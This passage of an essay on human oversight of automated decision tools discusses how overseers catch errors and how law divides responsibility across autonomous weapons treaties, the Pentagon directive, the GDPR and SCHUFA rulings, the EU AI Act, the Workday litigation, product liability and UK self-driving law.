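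An overseer's own first judgement is also independent information, which is probably why people in Green and Chen's experiment did best when they made a prediction before seeing the score. Both aircraft experiments used this order too, so crews who see the machine's label before they look at the aircraft may do worse than the cadets did.

Overseers need the authority to refuse a machine's recommendation, but that authority is not enough, since the American judges who overruled risk scores had full authority to do so. Formal authority can also be limited in practice. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of government detention, found that when officers began to disagree slightly more often with a risk tool, supervisors became more likely to overrule their decisions to release people.

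Feedback can make people's predictions worse. In the 2019 experiment, participants who learned each outcome did worse than those who saw only the score. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, and after seeing the first outcome, many participants began predicting a 0% or 100% chance of default. They might have learned more from being told how many of the last hundred similar borrowers had defaulted.

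An agency can measure how well its overseers catch errors by adding old cases, whose correct answers are known, to their normal work. Suppose its algorithm refuses 1,000 claims, and the caseworkers overseeing it reverse 60% of the wrong refusals but also 4% of the correct ones.

| | Algorithm wrong in 10% of refusals | Algorithm wrong in 5% of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 50 |
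| Wrong refusals that caseworkers reverse | 60 | 30 |
| Correct refusals that caseworkers reverse | 36 | 38 |
| Errors after review | 76 | 58 |

The same caseworkers reduce the errors of the worse algorithm and add to those of the better one. Reviewing the better algorithm's decisions prevents the refusal of 30 honest people but adds 38 payments to people who don't qualify, so it still does more good than harm if refusing an honest person is at least 1.3 times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify. The agency has to make that judgement itself. If it buys a better algorithm, it should test its caseworkers again.

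## Where the law places the duties

Courts can't punish a scorecard or a munition, so legislators put the duties on people and organisations. They can tell a manufacturer what to build into a component, make an agency assess the whole system, require a trained person to watch it, or forbid a use. Most laws on decision components combine several of these, and the combinations for weapons and loans are very different.

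### The UN text on autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. States have not agreed on a treaty specific to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. They are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

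In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the convention adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible instrument. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a networked sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it could help find a target. Many states must review the legality of new weapons, and these reviews may now have to cover much more than the munition.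 People who think ethical constraint belongs in the design of the whole system have reason to welcome this wider scope, although it isn't clear that the experts intended it.

The dispute over the description's exception for a "specific group of targets" could matter more in practice. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that this means a group picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it chooses the targets within it, the exception doesn't apply. On this reading, the munition that looks for armoured vehicles along a road is an autonomous weapon, but one sent against the vehicles in a particular depot may not be.

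OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* reports that the Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the wording "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that an army could otherwise describe a group by its appearance, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and claim the exception. The chair's explanation in the meeting rules this out, but it is not part of the text.

### "Not on machines"

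The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, a principle that the convention's members had already accepted in 2019. The law is therefore consistent with the view of philosophers who deny that a munition can have duties.

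The draft then recommends that states keep a weapon's effects predictable and under control by limiting the types of target, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it can make on its own. It also recommends making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission through learning. The munition over the road already has a target type, an area and a two-hour limit. Since it destroys itself when it dives, it can make only one attack.

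These are all methods of outcome control, and none needs a component that understands anything. They also don't guarantee that an attack is lawful. On the road far behind the front, an army that had measured its classifier's errors could predict the effects very well, including that about half the vehicles it hit would be civilian. A separate rule in the draft would forbid that use, because it bans weapons whose effects people can't both anticipate *and* limit as the law requires.

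Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text before its adoption. Several of the changes concern which people have duties and what the duties cover:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
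| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No references to design or development |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference to ethical considerations |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

The second change matters most for the division of duties because it shifts attention from the engineers who choose the training images and the staff who set the threshold to the commander who launches the weapon. Yet the commander can do little about a bad classifier except refuse to use it. The adopted text also no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which commanders need to judge a weapon before launching it.

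The delegates understood the change in word order as a choice between two of the main views in this debate. OhmyNews reports that Egypt objected to putting control first, because a state might then claim to comply just by fitting the machine with safety devices. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgement first. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted control first, and they won. Ireland and Norway did get a sentence added stating that, however control is exercised, human beings must use their judgement to work out what measures the law requires, and must then carry them out.

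That sentence is a reasonable compromise. It lets an army rely on fences, timers and target limits, as supporters of outcome control suggest, but a person has to decide that these are enough for the particular attack, though not approve each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this, but opponents of delegation could not. The December draft did not include the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people, although it recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military objects.

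None of this is binding yet. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties each state already has, and that the references to control and judgement don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's Review Conference came next, opening in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ending early on 21 November. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate based on the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including a majority of the convention's members.

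Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block it. Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

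The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", the conference president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before, Anews reports. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines, but the countries that objected in Geneva would probably not join it.

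### The Pentagon's directive

Until there is a treaty, most of the detailed rules are national. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, although many people take it to mean that a person must approve each attack. The primer also states that the United States doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term that doesn't set one fixed level of judgment for every case.

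The directive is more definite about testing and approval. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use. A substantial change to the software, targets or setting requires new approval. An army with approval to use a weapon near the front might therefore need further approval before moving it to the road behind the front, where the classifier does badly.

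The directive is a version of outcome control in which particular officials answer for the result. It also requires technology that the relevant staff can understand and audit, which shows that states can regulate design when they want to. The UN text no longer mentions this requirement.

The directive has some large exceptions. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects don't need the senior approvals if an operator supervises them. This exception makes sense for a ship's gun, but it probably also covers missile-defence systems like the Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, although Congress must be told of any waiver. The directive applies only to weapons, so software that just suggests targets to an officer seems to fall outside it.

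The rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. But it doesn't specify what that judgement involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

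### When a score is the decision

The law on approvals gives the affected person far more protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, put their side of the case and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

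In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA had argued that the rule on automated decisions didn't apply to it, because it only calculated scores and the lenders made the decisions. The court reasoned that this reading would leave a gap in applicants' protection, because the only company able to explain the score would have no duty to do so. It left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

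The judgment puts a legal duty on the people who control the component. It also makes the rule harder to evade by adding an overseer who approves everything, the loophole that Green warned about. A loan officer who almost always follows the score might not exempt the lender or the agency, because the rule depends on how much the score influenced the result. Oddly, this means SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers behave, since the same score could be an automated decision at one bank and advice at another.

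The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, a newer law, deals with lending directly. From 20 November 2026, it requires lenders to assess consumers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If the assessment involves automated processing, even in part, the applicant can ask for an explanation, put their own view and request a human review. The lender that refused the Finnish applicant never asked about his income, so it would have broken the first of these rules whether or not the refusal was discriminatory. This is one of the few places where the law specifies what an approval component must take into account.

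By contrast, a British Act of 2025 drops the presumption that a person should normally make significant decisions. Organisations can now automate most of them without relying on one of the old exceptions, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

### What counts as an explanation

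In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She asked how the assessment worked, and the credit agency claimed trade secrecy, much as SCHUFA had. The EU Court of Justice decided that people have a right to learn, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The agency could not satisfy this right by handing over a complicated formula, but it might by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

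SCHUFA's newer score shows how an agency could explain a refusal. A default settled a year ago lowers a consumer's score by 129 points. If a lender's cut-off were 700 and she scored 620, the agency could tell her that without the default she would have scored 749 and passed. This would be useful because she could check whether the default was real. But she still wouldn't know whether a settled debt ought to count for so much, because the explanation gives the cause of her refusal without the lender's justification for it.

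The court also limited companies' use of trade secrecy to withhold information. A company that wants to withhold something must show it to the data protection authority or a judge, who then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A national law can't automatically exclude explanations whenever a business secret is involved. A lender would need this information to apply the lending rule that sends a refusal to a loan officer if sex or mother tongue affected the score, but the judgment gives it to the applicant, not the lender.

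American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain, so a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't find out the reasons for the refusals.

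Under this duty, an American lender that used the Finnish scorecard would have had to name the applicant's sex as a reason in any honest letter, and so admit to illegal discrimination. A lender that knows it must write such letters has a motive to inspect the scorecard first. But the regulation doesn't require it to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough.

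### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the component's design in more detail. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, including the munition.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The caseworker who had 67 seconds for each file may not have had enough support to meet this requirement. The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but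 the experiments on oversight suggest that awareness is unlikely to be enough. These provisions do not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

Providers must also run a risk management process and reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This closely matches outcome control and has the same weakness, because the Act doesn't say how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Providers of credit and benefits systems normally check their own compliance. Public bodies and lenders that deploy these systems must assess the effect on people's rights before they start, so at least one party other than the provider considers it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in it.

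These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a later amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of these kinds and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. A credit-scoring system already on the market when the duties start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly.

A second limit is that the Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A hand-made table of points, or software like Michigan's MiDAS or Australia's Robodebt, may therefore fall outside it. MiDAS and Robodebt both did great harm with simple arithmetic, so the sophistication of a component is a poor guide to how much regulation it needs. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is not limited to AI.

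Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality. Another forbids certain kinds of social scoring, in which people suffer for behaviour unrelated to the matter at hand. The preamble's justification for the ban on crime prediction is that people should be judged on what they have actually done. That is close to Susienka's complaint about getting a report on people like her instead of a judgment on her case, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't answer it. So legislators have accepted the case against delegation for a few narrow practices, but not for killing.

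### A vendor as the employer's agent

Many anti-discrimination laws were written for employers and lenders that make their own decisions. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee reported that this is still a problem in Britain (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). It found that existing law puts most of the burden on the organisations that deploy AI and little on the developers who build it, and that regulators can't test a system before its release. The committee wants a new AI Bill and an independent oversight body.

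In the United States, a job applicant is trying to hold the developer liable under older law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that it only sold software and that its customers did the hiring.

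American employment law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Mobley's claim that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers relied on Workday to reject some candidates and recommend others, a job that people traditionally did. The judge contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort candidates by its own criteria, where the software takes no part in deciding. She added that treating decisions made through software differently from those made by people could leave the anti-discrimination laws with very little force.

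An agent in this legal sense is someone who acts on another's behalf, so the agent in the case is the company Workday, and the software has no duties. The legal question is what task the employer delegated and to whom, whether the software is a minimal agent or a table of points. For a narrow component, this is a better question than whether the machine is autonomous, because even a very simple scorecard can perform the whole task of rejecting people.

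In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had said in its filings that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a vendor that sells one screening tool to thousands of employers could be liable for its effects at all of them, so it would have a strong reason to test the tool before selling it. The employers would remain liable too.

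### Paying for the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm they have already suffered, which rules about design and oversight do little to help with. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it replaces rules from 1985 for products that come onto the market after that date. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. If faulty software makes an insulin pump give a patient too much insulin and she is injured, she can claim from the pump's maker. She can also claim from the firm that made the software if the pump's maker had it built in.

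The directive largely avoids the dispute about responsibility gaps because nobody has to be to blame for a manufacturer to be liable. On compensation, its preamble contradicts Matthias by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective once the claimant shows that this is likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence. Manufacturers can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter for AI, though countries may restrict it.

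The directive does much less for refused applicants. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. If an algorithm wrongly refuses a woman's housing claim and she loses her flat, she can't use the directive to recover the cost. She might in theory claim for a psychiatric illness, but she would have to persuade a court that the software was unsafe, which is an unusual way to describe a program that approves claims.

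The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have suited her better. It covered claims in which the victim has to show fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of wrongful refusals are left with national law, discrimination claims and the GDPR, which allows compensation for breaches of its own rules. Compensation in the EU is therefore easiest to get for harms that engineers have long treated as safety matters. Victims have more to prove in cases like the Finnish one, where the fault lay in the reasons for the refusal.

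### A company in place of the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more directly than any of these laws. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its *authorised self-driving entity* and take responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to do the job. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation. It can be a crime for the company or its managers to give false safety information or leave out important facts, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result.

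The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly asks them to. If they don't take over within the time allowed, they lose this immunity. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must supervise the journey.

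The Act is meant to keep the person in the seat from becoming one of Elish's moral crumple zones. It also meets much of what tracing requires, because someone able to understand the system has to accept responsibility before it goes on the road. But it does this by making the company answerable, without treating the person in the seat as in control of each manoeuvre. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer pays victims before blame is settled and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

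The Act also sets a rough standard for how safe a machine must be. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to become safer overall. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, which fits Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that people may demand more of machines than of each other. It works because driving has a familiar human standard and accidents are easy to count. A benefits agency could borrow the idea of an authorised entity quite easily, but it would have to define for itself what counts as a careful and competent decision to refuse a claim.

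The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, the person at the wheel of a private car is legally its driver, no matter how much of the steering the software does.
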